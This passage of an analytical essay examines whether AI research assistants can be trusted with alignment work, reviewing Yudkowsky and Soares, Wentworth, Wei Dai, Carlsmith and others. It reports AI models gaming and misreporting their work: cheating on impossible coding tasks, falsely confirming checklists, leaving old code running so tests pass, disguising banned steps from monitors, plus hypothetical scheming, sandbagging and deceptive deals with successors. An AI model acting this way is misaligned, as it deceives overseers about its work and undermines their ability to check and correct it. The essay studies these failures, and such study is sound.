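A milder example comes from AI. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security rules in that set. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the new version no longer required Anthropic to be able to stop theft by employees who already had some access to the systems that handle the model. The timing doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic may have decided that the old rule was unrealistic, and companies should correct bad rules. But when a company loosens a limit just before it would apply, outsiders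 should ask for a reason that would have been convincing a year earlier.

Another sign is that people check evidence closely only when they dislike it. Fisher held the large studies linking smoking to cancer to a high standard but accepted weaker evidence for his own theory. He cited data showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than other twins did. This suggested that genes influence whether people smoke, but it didn't show that the same genes cause lung cancer, which his argument also required. The chess researchers did something similar when they counted a strange move as a hack without checking whether the model had blundered.

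Psychologists can measure this habit. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed. Those who believed that an unchanged strip was bad news about their health waited longer to accept the result, and were more likely to test themselves again, than those who believed it was good news. An outsider could check an AI company for the same habit by comparing how often it reruns safety tests that a model fails with how often it reruns those that a model passes. A small difference would mean little, because rerunning a failed test helps to find the fault. But if the company checks every failure for errors in the test and never checks a pass, some mistaken passes will go unnoticed.

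It can also be a sign of motivated reasoning when people's reasons change but their conclusion doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares say this of developers who now talk about the need to beat China, and Barnett and colleagues say it of Yudkowsky and Soares's response to friendly language models. This sign is weaker than the others because the world changes too. Chinese companies were much less of a threat to OpenAI's lead when it began in 2015, so someone could honestly have come to that reason later. A better test is to ask people now what would change their minds, write down the answer, and see what they do if it happens.

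## Checking AI assistants: whether pessimists distrust their motives, their reliability or both

Human researchers know that a fatal mistake would kill them too. AI companies hope to hand much of their alignment research to AI research assistants, which may have no such stake. OpenAI built its main alignment program around this handover. That program has collapsed, but Anthropic now seems to treat the handover as central to its own strategy, according to Yudkowsky and Soares in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website.

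In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why people find automating this research attractive. If AI systems soon do most of the work of making AI more capable, while a few slow humans work on making it safe, the humans probably won't have enough time. Some of the critics' objections concern the AI assistant's motives, and others concern the quality of its work.

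### Four imaginary assistants

Suppose an AI company can choose between four assistants, and somebody has honestly labeled each one:

- An *honest and able* assistant wants a safe outcome, doesn't mislead anyone, and is usually right about alignment.
- An *honest but unreliable* assistant wants a safe outcome too, but is often wrong without realizing it.
- A *hostile but able* assistant understands alignment very well and will mislead people in pursuit of some other aim.
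- A *hostile and unreliable* assistant also has some other aim, but its research and its schemes are often mistaken.

Hardly anyone would knowingly pick a hostile assistant, and an able one is worse because it can hide more. You learn most about a critic by offering them the honest but unreliable assistant. A critic who objects only to AI systems' motives should be happy with it. If they turn it down, they have an objection that good motives wouldn't remove. A critic who doubts even the honest and able assistant must be worried about something else, such as the people using it.

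A critic may like one of the four kinds of assistant in principle and still think that nobody could tell whether a real assistant was of that kind.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on an AI that could solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument starts from the difficulty of the problem. Scientists have tried for seventy years to understand intelligence well enough to craft it, and have made only a little progress. An AI that could finish the job would have to be smart enough to be "dangerous, strategic, and deceptive".

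Yudkowsky thinks an AI able to help with alignment would also be able to do harm, because a hostile AI would need the same knowledge. Alignment work requires understanding how to design other AI systems, how people think, how computer security fails and how an AI might turn on its makers. He is less worried about an AI that only understands biology, though he doesn't call that safe either.

An AI with all these abilities could still be friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be, because they think developers can't make a powerful AI friendly by training a weaker one to act helpfully. They also doubt that catching a hostile assistant would help much, because developers who find a flaw in its plan can keep asking for new ones until they get one too complicated for them to find the flaw. In one story they tell, a young AI tells its operators that it will betray them when it matures.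 The company decides that alarmist writing has contaminated the training data and trains the AI to stop saying such things, which removes the warning without making the AI any safer.

The secondary argument holds even if the AI isn't hostile. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't tell right solutions to the alignment problem from wrong ones. As evidence, they cite the field's poor record at telling good plans from bad even when "everybody is a human, nobody is trying to fool them" and researchers have years to think.

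In an example Carlsmith quotes from Yudkowsky, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued for ten years about whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, a much more optimistic alignment researcher. Yudkowsky thinks both men are honest, yet their listeners couldn't work out who was right. If listeners split evenly between two contradictory views, at least half of them are wrong, even if none of them has a bad motive.

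Yudkowsky and Soares distrust both the motives and the reliability of AI assistants. They would turn down an honest but unreliable assistant because nobody would catch its mistakes. They would presumably accept an honest and able one, since Yudkowsky has said that people who had a very smart AI aligned with humanity would already have solved the problem. But they don't expect anyone to get one, they explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, because developers have no set of known right answers for training an AI to do good alignment research and no way to check what it proposes.

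Both arguments depend on alignment being extremely hard. If a fairly weak AI could make real progress, it might not be dangerous, and people might be able to follow its reasoning. The long argument over Yudkowsky and Christiano is also weaker evidence for pessimism than it seems. Carlsmith notes that the debate about alignment is still young, and much of it concerned machines that nobody had built. People may agree faster once they can test more of the claims. But nobody can safely test how a superintelligence behaves when it really could take over, so the long argument is hard to dismiss as evidence on that question.

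### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worries more about the people who give the assistant its instructions. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it's possible in principle.

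Even an honest expert may fail such a client, either by ignoring the impossible parts of the request and guessing wrongly at what the client needs, or because each wrongly thinks they have understood the other. A dishonest expert can hand over work that looks right and hide its faults. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle, and he thinks people who hand alignment research to an AI will be very ignorant clients.

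In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question on the internet, so its answer is neither a lie nor an honest opinion. A colleague examines the model's inner workings and confirms that it is only predicting text. The boss decides that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive them.

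The boss checked for bad motives and took the result as evidence that the answer was right, much as people do when they reason from shared fate. Wentworth thinks at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI would spot this particular mistake, but he expects the mistakes that occur in practice to be subtler.

Choosing a different assistant doesn't solve the problem, because ignorant clients can't recognize good experts. Wentworth quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who says that people without taste can't hire a good designer because they can't judge a portfolio. Developers who train an AI by rewarding the answers they like have the same problem. If they can't tell expert work on alignment from confident nonsense, they will reward both, and they can't improve by trial and error if they don't notice their errors.

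Yudkowsky and Soares have a more everyday example of a client like this. Official guidelines used to call for passwords full of capitals, digits and symbols. A well-known web comic calculated that a computer making 1,000 guesses a second would need three days to guess a short password of this kind, and 550 years to guess four common words in a row. The guidelines' writer apologized in 2017, but banks were still enforcing the old rules in 2025. Bank bosses don't want thieves in their customers' accounts, but they may not know whether to believe the critics or their own expensive consultants.

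Better tools can prevent some mistakes. Wentworth retells a story about a plane whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked like the one for the flaps beside it. Putting a rubber wheel on the landing gear lever fixed the problem. But whoever designs such a tool for alignment research has to know which mistakes to prevent. His main advice is therefore that people who hope to use AI for alignment should learn much more about aligning AI that is smarter than they are. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, whereas making the AI more expert or less deceptive does almost nothing about their ignorance. In 2025, he went further and argued that slop is more likely than scheming to lead to catastrophe.

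Wentworth allows that the honest and reliable one of the four assistants might do the right thing even if its client is confused. But he doesn't expect an ignorant client to find that assistant, or to know if they had been given the honest but unreliable one instead.

In a review of Wentworth's post, another reader objected that checking an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can still learn something from an expert. If checking weren't easier, the reviewer argued, someone who really had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong solution would. The reviewer didn't think this made outsourcing safe, because a reckless company could ask its own AI about alignment and then carry out whatever reckless plan it suggested. Outsourcing might work for people who moved one step at a time and had strong protection against deception, but the reviewer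 said nobody yet knew how to build that protection.

Yudkowsky denies that alignment work is easier to check than to do. Scientists can test an AI's claim about how a protein folds by examining the protein, but an alignment method might pass every test on a weak AI and then fail on one strong enough to kill the testers. He also doesn't think asking for a mathematical proof would help much, because people would first need a theorem that actually guaranteed their safety, and anyone who could state it would have nearly solved the problem.

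Each side is right about part of the job. If an assistant points out an error in a safety argument, a person can often confirm it. A report that the argument contains no errors takes much more checking, and a safety verdict depends on that report.

### Wei Dai on innocent mistakes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, separates the two objections more clearly than anyone else here. He says an AI assistant may not try very hard to solve alignment, because it cares more about other things, such as appearing to succeed. Or it may try hard and still make innocent mistakes because it isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems. He suspects the innocent mistakes could be more dangerous.

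His reason is that people can see when an AI isn't really trying. It cuts corners on easy tasks too, and he thinks this already contributes to public dislike of AI. Suppose developers fix this and their assistants seem fairly well aligned. The assistants still can't reliably solve the hard problems, but their solutions look good to people and to the assistants themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents with no plan to sabotage anything could produce "catastrophically misleading safety assessments".

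Better motives could make things worse if they led people to check less. In an invented example, an assistant gets 40% of its results wrong, partly through carelessness that everyone can see. Its developers therefore check everything and catch 70% of the errors, which leaves 12% of all results wrong and undetected. They then train a more conscientious assistant that gets only 20% wrong. Because it seems trustworthy, they check only a quarter of its work and catch 17.5% of its errors. This leaves 16.5% of all results wrong and undetected, so the developers believe more false results than they did with the first assistant.

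Wei Dai's ranking depends on which bad motive the AI has. An AI that just wants to look successful will often reveal this on easy tasks. A scheming AI might do easy tasks perfectly, since it has little to gain from failing at them, and sabotage only important research. Its motives could then be as hard to detect as an innocent mistake.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

Carlsmith treats poor evaluation and scheming as separate problems, and thinks people have "a real shot" at overcoming both. He asks less of an AI assistant than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He thinks it only has to match the best human alignment researchers, and that people can keep supervising it.

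He points out that people can judge research by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgments combine the two. For example, a manager who reviews an employee's code may be able to catch accidental bugs but not bugs the employee has deliberately hidden. So the review is enough only if the manager also has reason to think the employee is honest.

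Suppose that the code contains a serious bug, and that the manager's review misses 10% of accidental bugs and 70% of planted ones (these numbers are invented). If there is a 1% chance that the employee planted the bug, the review will miss it about 11% of the time. If there is a 50% chance, an equally careful review will miss it 40% of the time.

Carlsmith notes that we often have good evidence that human colleagues are trying their best, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Shared fate is part of that evidence. A colleague's wish to live is a reason to worry less about deliberate sabotage, so an ordinary review may be enough for their work when it wouldn't be for an AI's, though the manager still has to catch accidental bugs.

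Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems that can do alignment research may not scheme at all, because they may not need long-term goals or much awareness of their situation. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If later models do scheme, developers may be able to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, they might get useful research from a scheming AI by checking its work very strictly and closing off its chances to escape. He finds this frightening and would look for another plan first. A scheming AI could also hold back its best ideas, and checking the work it did hand over would not reveal this.

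He would presumably accept the honest but unreliable assistant for research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Anthropic has since reported that AI agents found ways to reduce measurable faults such as deception in AI models, the sort of task he is most hopeful about. He is less confident about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, such as an overall strategy for making superintelligence safe. He hopes that AI assistants will do an enormous amount of testable research first, and that people will use the results to build better checks for the rest.

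The plan could fail if developers need those better checks before they have them. Carlsmith also concedes that a company can try again if bad AI research ruins an attempt to make a more capable model, but might not be able to if the research leaves a critical flaw in a safety case.

Proof that an assistant was honest would remove much of Carlsmith's worry but less of the others'. Neither Wei Dai nor Carlsmith directly says what would change his mind, so the entries below that begin with "presumably" are inferences.

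| Author | Objection to motives | Objection to reliability | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI able to solve alignment could deceive people and would probably have aims of its own | People can't tell right proposals from wrong ones, even when everyone is honest | For Yudkowsky, a way to verify a proposal even if the AI might be lying |
| Wentworth | An AI might hide problems, but this isn't the main obstacle | Users know too little to choose a good assistant, ask the right questions or notice failure | Users who understand how to align AI much smarter than people |
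| Wei Dai | An AI may care more about appearing to succeed, but people can often see this | Innocent mistakes on hard problems may be worse because they are harder to see | Presumably, evidence that AI reliably solves hard alignment problems instead of producing convincing answers |
| Carlsmith | Scheming could ruin the research, but developers may be able to prevent it or work around it | People have a weak record of judging research that they can't test | Presumably, he would lose hope if better checks failed or scheming proved unmanageable |

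### Why enhanced humans would need more than good motives

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather raise the intelligence of human researchers, perhaps through biotechnology, and give them years or decades to solve alignment. They think this is the most promising of several options but are very unsure it would work. The enhanced researchers would presumably die in an AI catastrophe like anyone else, so the proposal is a good test of how much Yudkowsky and Soares value shared fate.

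Yudkowsky and Soares trust human motives much more than an AI's. They call humans "pre-aligned", since even the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as the rest of us, and a modest rise in intelligence would leave a person's brain and emotions much the same. They still want to choose people who are already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They also think it's reasonable to worry that such a group might try to seize power. They don't mention the researchers' own wish to survive as a safeguard.

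Good motives would still not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans are not yet intelligent enough for "thinking they have a solution" to be strong evidence that they have one. They compare the problem to alchemy, whose practitioners reliably fooled themselves about turning lead into gold. Enhanced researchers would have to notice when they were rationalizing. They could still make many mistakes, but they would have to avoid systematic overconfidence in difficult new fields, without the frequent feedback that helps weather forecasters stay calibrated.

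Two comparisons separate Yudkowsky and Soares's objections about judgment from their objections about motives. They prefer an enhanced researcher to an ordinary one, and since both have much the same motives and the same stake in survival, the reason must be better judgment. They would also prefer the enhanced researcher to an AI with equally good judgment, because of motives. The first comparison shows that they don't think a well-meaning human who would die with everyone else is good enough. Yudkowsky includes himself, saying that he isn't smart enough to solve alignment and that if people kept making an AI smarter until he approved of its ideas, it would learn how to fool him.

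Linus Pauling's faith in vitamin C suggests that more intelligence may not bring better calibration. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some scientists do much better, such as Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people one or two steps beyond Einstein *might* begin to correct their own flaws, a hope based on a few remarkable people.

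The rest of us would also need to find out whether the enhancement had worked. We couldn't judge the enhanced researchers' alignment proposals directly, for the same reason we can't judge an AI's. We could test their calibration on questions whose answers we can verify, and hope it held for questions about superintelligence. This check is weaker than we would like, but it's easier to accept when the people being tested aren't trying to trick us.

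Carlsmith also asks in a note why enhanced humans would do better at solving alignment if AI systems as good as the best human researchers couldn't solve it. Enhanced humans would be better than today's best researchers, but developers could also build AI assistants that were, so greater ability doesn't by itself favor humans. To explain why humans would do better, Yudkowsky and Soares need their claim about motives. They think a more able AI becomes more dangerous, while a modestly more able human still wants roughly what other humans want.

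More time is another possible answer. Yudkowsky and Soares want the race to superintelligence to stop first, because they don't think even enhanced humans could win it. A long pause would give enhanced researchers decades to work, but it would also give ordinary researchers more time, with or without AI assistants. A fair comparison of the plans would therefore assume the same pause for each.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a similar objection to his argument. If people can't recognize a good alignment idea from an AI, they presumably can't recognize one from a human either, so human research is doomed too and Wentworth has given no reason to prefer it. Another commenter replied that people who want to outsource the problem are usually trying to avoid its hardest parts, so they haven't learned what a good answer would look like.

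That reply is a good defense of Wentworth's advice to learn more, but it isn't an objection to researchers who have already done the learning. Another participant expected alignment researchers to be central to any attempt to automate their work, and argued that researchers who could succeed with much more time would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI assistants of about human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the original objection. They think ordinary humans are nowhere near solving alignment, with or without AI assistants, so they want to make humans smarter.

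### Whether an AI assistant could share our fate

An AI assistant might have a stake of its own. If it has lasting goals and helps build a more powerful successor with different ones, the successor may replace it and ignore its goals as well as ours. Carlsmith points out that AI systems that escaped human control would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. One forum commenter, who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 60%, thinks humanity may gain another five percentage points of safety because mildly smart AI systems would refuse to build successors they knew they couldn't align.

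An assistant with its own goals would want to align the successor with those goals. Suppose it values things as they are at 30, a successor that shares its goals at 100, and any other successor at zero, including one that faithfully serves humans. It can keep things as they are by warning people not to build a successor. Or it can offer to help and secretly try to build a successor that shares its goals, which is worth 100 × q to it, where q is its estimate of the chance of success. Deceiving people is better for it than warning them only if q is above 0.3.

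If the assistant doubted its own ability, a stake like this would give it a reason to warn people about a successor that threatened both it and them. The assistant would still have no reason to help them build a successor that served humans, which is what the company wants it to do. Carlsmith adds that humans wouldn't necessarily be better off if rogue AI systems failed to solve their own alignment problem.

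The assistant might also make a deal with its successor. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that recommends an alignment method that seems to work while the new system is weak. Once the system is strong enough, it kills everyone and rewards the AI that recommended the method. An assistant that expected this reward wouldn't share our fate, since it would survive the catastrophe and profit from it.

Many assistants may have no stake in whether a successor replaces them. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to mind being replaced next year. It would need long-term goals and some awareness of its situation to fear replacement, and Carlsmith lists both among the conditions for scheming. Developers who gave an assistant long-term goals to make it more careful would also give it a possible reason to deceive them.

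Even an assistant that was afraid of its successor could misjudge the danger. Suppose the assistant in the example above had a 10% chance of aligning the successor with its own goals but believed the chance was 50%. It would go ahead when it should have warned everyone, and nine times out of ten the successor would have no use for the assistant or for us.

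## Judging alignment research from AI systems that are not trying to deceive

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute make the fullest case for worrying about innocent mistakes by AI assistants. They assume that the AI systems doing the research aren't scheming. They worry about research that fails while everyone believes it has succeeded, and leave aside cases where researchers know they have failed to align the next system and can at least stop.

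### From single results to an overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that builds a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. The first one isn't scheming, and it helps people work out how to align the second. If the evidence looks good enough, the company deploys the second, which helps with the third, and so on up to superintelligence. At every step, somebody has to make an *overall safety assessment*, which is an estimate, drawn from all the evidence, of the probability that the next system is safe, by which they mean that it isn't scheming. The assessment can be a safety case, a risk report or one expert's considered opinion.

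Small chances of error add up over such a series. Suppose every system in it is dangerous unless somebody notices, and each assessment has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of missing the danger. If the mistakes are independent, people will get ten assessments in a row right only about 60% of the time.

Much of the work behind an assessment is easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if success has a clear test, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code. A *fuzzy* task has no such test, though people may still judge it well. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they couldn't write down rules for deciding. The worrying tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which Bowkis and colleagues call *hard to supervise*.

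Deciding what a result shows about alignment is one such task. Researchers can't safely watch a very capable AI when it could do serious harm, so they have to study other things, such as its answers on honesty tests, its inner workings, or the behavior of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how much they can infer from these about the AI they are worried about. Combining many such results into one estimate is also hard, because the results may share a flaw that nobody has noticed.

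Tasks that look crisp can contain fuzzy subtasks. When an AI tests another AI for bad behavior, it has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret ambiguous responses. A person reviewing the work may check the code carefully without considering these choices.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can also fail at hard-to-supervise tasks. They say that at any given moment human alignment research could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and that we may be unable to tell which. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have been slower to correct their errors. An outsider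 who relied only on human researchers would still have to worry about errors in individual results and in how the researchers combined them.

### Ten results that share an assumption

In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an AI writes ten research papers, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so an error in that theory could weaken the evidence in every paper.

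If a system starts with a 50% chance of being unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 1. Each result that is twice as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one halves those odds. Ten such results, if they are independent, lower the odds to 1 to 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten results rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the results tell us nothing, so the chance that the system is unsafe is still 50%. Overall, the chance is

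0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times higher than before, even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake and each mentions the assumption openly. The error comes from treating ten papers as ten separate reasons for confidence.

| Number of reassuring results | Chance of "unsafe" if they are independent | Chance of "unsafe" if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
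| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10% |

After the first few results, more research of the same kind hardly helps. Testing the assumption would be much more useful. If researchers could lower the chance that it is false from 20% to 5%, the chance that the system is unsafe would fall from 10% to about 2.6%.

This calculation keeps the chance that the assumption is false at 20%, but ten good results in a row are also evidence about the assumption. Suppose that, when the assumption is true, a safe system does well on each test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. When the assumption is false, the tests might be so easy that every system does well on all of them. Ten good results would then raise the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to about 82%, and the chance that the system is unsafe would be about 41%. But if systems do well on each test only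 half the time when the assumption is false, ten good results in a row would be very unlikely in that case, and the chance that the system is unsafe would drop to about 0.3%. An outsider should therefore ask how often a worthless test would have produced a bad result before taking comfort from a perfect record.

Real assessors don't know the 20% figure either, and may not know that the assumption exists. Bowkis and colleagues mention *gradient hacking*, in which an AI deliberately influences its own training. Many papers might reasonably assume that current models can't do this. If a new model could, the conclusions of all those papers would fail at once.

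### Why reviewers may miss more of an AI's errors

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for thinking that errors in AI research will be harder to catch than errors in human research.

They start with training. Developers reward an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are mostly ones that people don't notice. Suppose an AI makes 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in every 100 results, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 11 errors and miss 9. Developers then train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts until it no longer makes obvious errors. Half of those errors become correct work, and the other half become subtle errors, which reviewers usually approve. The AI now makes 15 errors instead of 20, so its work has improved. But reviewers catch only 3 of them and miss 12. (These numbers are invented too.)

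AI systems may also make strange mistakes. An AI might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested could see the name. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. But strange mistakes aren't always harder to catch, because people who make different mistakes are often better at checking each other than people who make the same ones. Human reviewers could have this advantage when they check an AI's work.

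Copies of one AI system share their training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Human researchers also have biases in common, but they didn't all learn from the same data in the same way. AI systems can also produce so many results that reviewers have to hurry, and links between the results become harder to see. Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that no human can follow, and then human reviewers couldn't find the errors in them.

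Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI errors are likely to be harder to spot than human ones, so AI research could contain more errors after human review than similar work by people. They don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in each kind of research.

### Models that learn to look successful

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models, as evidence that models already mislead people about difficult work. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of attempts. These figures measure different behaviors, so they don't show which model is more honest.

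Ryan Greenblatt gives a comparable figure in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks, even with clear instructions not to, and he says earlier models did about the same. It isn't clear that this is an improvement on the 45%, because Opus 4.7 got no such instructions in that test. Both companies have released newer models since then. An impossible task leaves no honest way to succeed, so these rates show how models behave when they are stuck. Models probably cheat less in ordinary work.

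Greenblatt is more concerned about a kind of misleading behavior that is harder to count. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often oversold their work and played down its problems. In one case, he asked the AI to rewrite a program so that it could run other jobs while waiting for one to finish. The AI wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The old tests still passed because the old code was still running. In its summary, the AI presented this as a way to keep the program compatible with its earlier version.

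In another case, he wanted a set of questions that take several steps to answer, but the AI wrote questions that gave away one of the steps. It showed him a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it immediately when he asked whether it noticed any issues.

This was hard to stop. Greenblatt made one model confirm that it had completed a checklist before it could finish, and it sometimes did so falsely. A second AI that reviewed the work usually described it more accurately. But the first AI's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work was better than it was, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer what type of cheating to look for. With a lot of effort, he fixed about 80% of one problem and about half of another.

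This is one expert's experience, and he says his tasks bring out more of these problems than typical use does. His tasks are often very hard, take a long time, and have no automatic check, but the same is often true of alignment research.

Greenblatt suspects that developers graded hard-to-check tasks badly in training, and so rewarded models for appearing to succeed. A model could pick up many small habits this way, such as skipping the awkward part of a task and not mentioning it. He calls the result *apparent-success-seeking*. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging his work.

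This is hard to classify as a failure of motive or of reliability. Of the four imaginary assistants in the last section, the honest but unreliable one seems closest, since these models have no rival plan. But an honest assistant who noticed a serious flaw would mention it without being asked, and a hostile one would have no reason to admit it as soon as someone asked.

Asking the AI directly about flaws in its work can help separate the two kinds of failure. If it immediately names the flaw, it had the ability to find it, so developers need to change what they reward. If it still sees nothing wrong, it may need more ability. Greenblatt thought both kinds were involved in cases he saw where a model quietly relaxed the requirements of a hard task. The model may not have understood why the requirements mattered, and it may also have learned in training that nobody would object.

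The distinction matters because making models more capable does little to fix apparent-success-seeking. Greenblatt has the impression that models are getting better at seeming useful faster than at being useful, at least on work that is hard to check. He thinks the most likely outcome, around the time that AI takes over AI research, is a world he calls "Slopolis", where even very capable systems do sloppy work and make it look good.

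He is more hopeful about the particular problems he saw. In April 2026, he gave a 70% chance that they would be much reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. These forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models of the time. He expected stopping early for no good reason to decrease faster than overselling. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts often disagree.

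### Ten problems with a score

AI researchers do much better when they have a reliable way to tell whether they are succeeding. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of other models. The behaviors were:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs,
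- helping with harmful requests that users have disguised,
- obeying instructions hidden in a document,
- seeking power,
- saying things the model knows to be false,
- making claims that a source doesn't support,
- social bias,
- revealing private information,
- exploiting a flawed target instead of doing what the user wants, and
- concealing uncertainty.

For each behavior, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read other AI systems' survey of earlier research and could see one another's results. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked, and then used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the AI researchers never saw.

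The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which heavily penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one test and 8% on another would score 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 29%. A method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

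The AI researchers improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviors, and their top methods also did better on an extra test whose score they hadn't tried to improve. When an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke bad behavior, the trained models did better in nearly all of them. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. So it's unlikely that the AI researchers had only found a way to beat particular tests.

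Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviors. These researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven behaviors, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the AI researchers off with a human idea didn't help them.

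This comparison doesn't show that the AI had better ideas. The humans submitted 30 ideas, or about four for each behavior, and couldn't revise them after seeing a result. The AI researchers tried roughly 150 methods for each. If all those ideas had come at random from the same pool, the best of the 150 would beat the best of the four about 97% of the time, and the AI would win all seven contests more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues make a similar point and say this isn't a direct comparison. Trying 150 ideas is still an advantage, since an AI researcher costs about $4 an hour and the humans cost $150, but only if there is a trustworthy score for picking out the best one.

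Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, because the AI researchers had tried to cheat. In 26 cases, the AI researcher resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which one called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or tried to disguise a banned step from the AI that approved their plans. None of these became a winning method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that monitors found, and the monitor that confirmed each case was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed the same mistakes as the AI researchers.

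The methods showed signs of the shared assumptions that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. For the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of the methods trained the model on better answers it had produced itself. For power seeking, 95% used *preference optimization*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. So 150 methods for one behavior contained far fewer than 150 independent ideas. The AI researchers did sometimes change approach when something else worked better. They had also read the same survey and seen one another's results, so the similarity may come as much from the setup as from the AI.

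Even a study with clear scores needed human judgment. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed a model's other abilities, and they report that the winning methods largely preserved those abilities. According to an appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, models became worse at following precise instructions after training on each of the ten behaviors, by between 9.5 and 12 points out of 100 in five cases. Every drop passed the check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The appendix explains that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that a model's abilities are unchanged.

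Any one of these drops could be due to chance. But if training had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent experiments would all show drops only 1 time in 1,024. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten experiments used only five different models and the same 200 prompts. Five independent results would all be drops 1 time in 32. Training probably does lower scores, but it takes judgment to say how strong the evidence is. Combining ten papers into an overall safety assessment poses the same problem, on a question that matters much more.

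In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each AI helps to align its successor. The trained model scored 65% in the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score in the same kind of audit that measured its success, whereas in the main experiments the audit was a separate check. Chen and colleagues say that the result covers only the ten behaviors and shouldn't be taken as a measure of overall alignment.

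### Two research questions without a score

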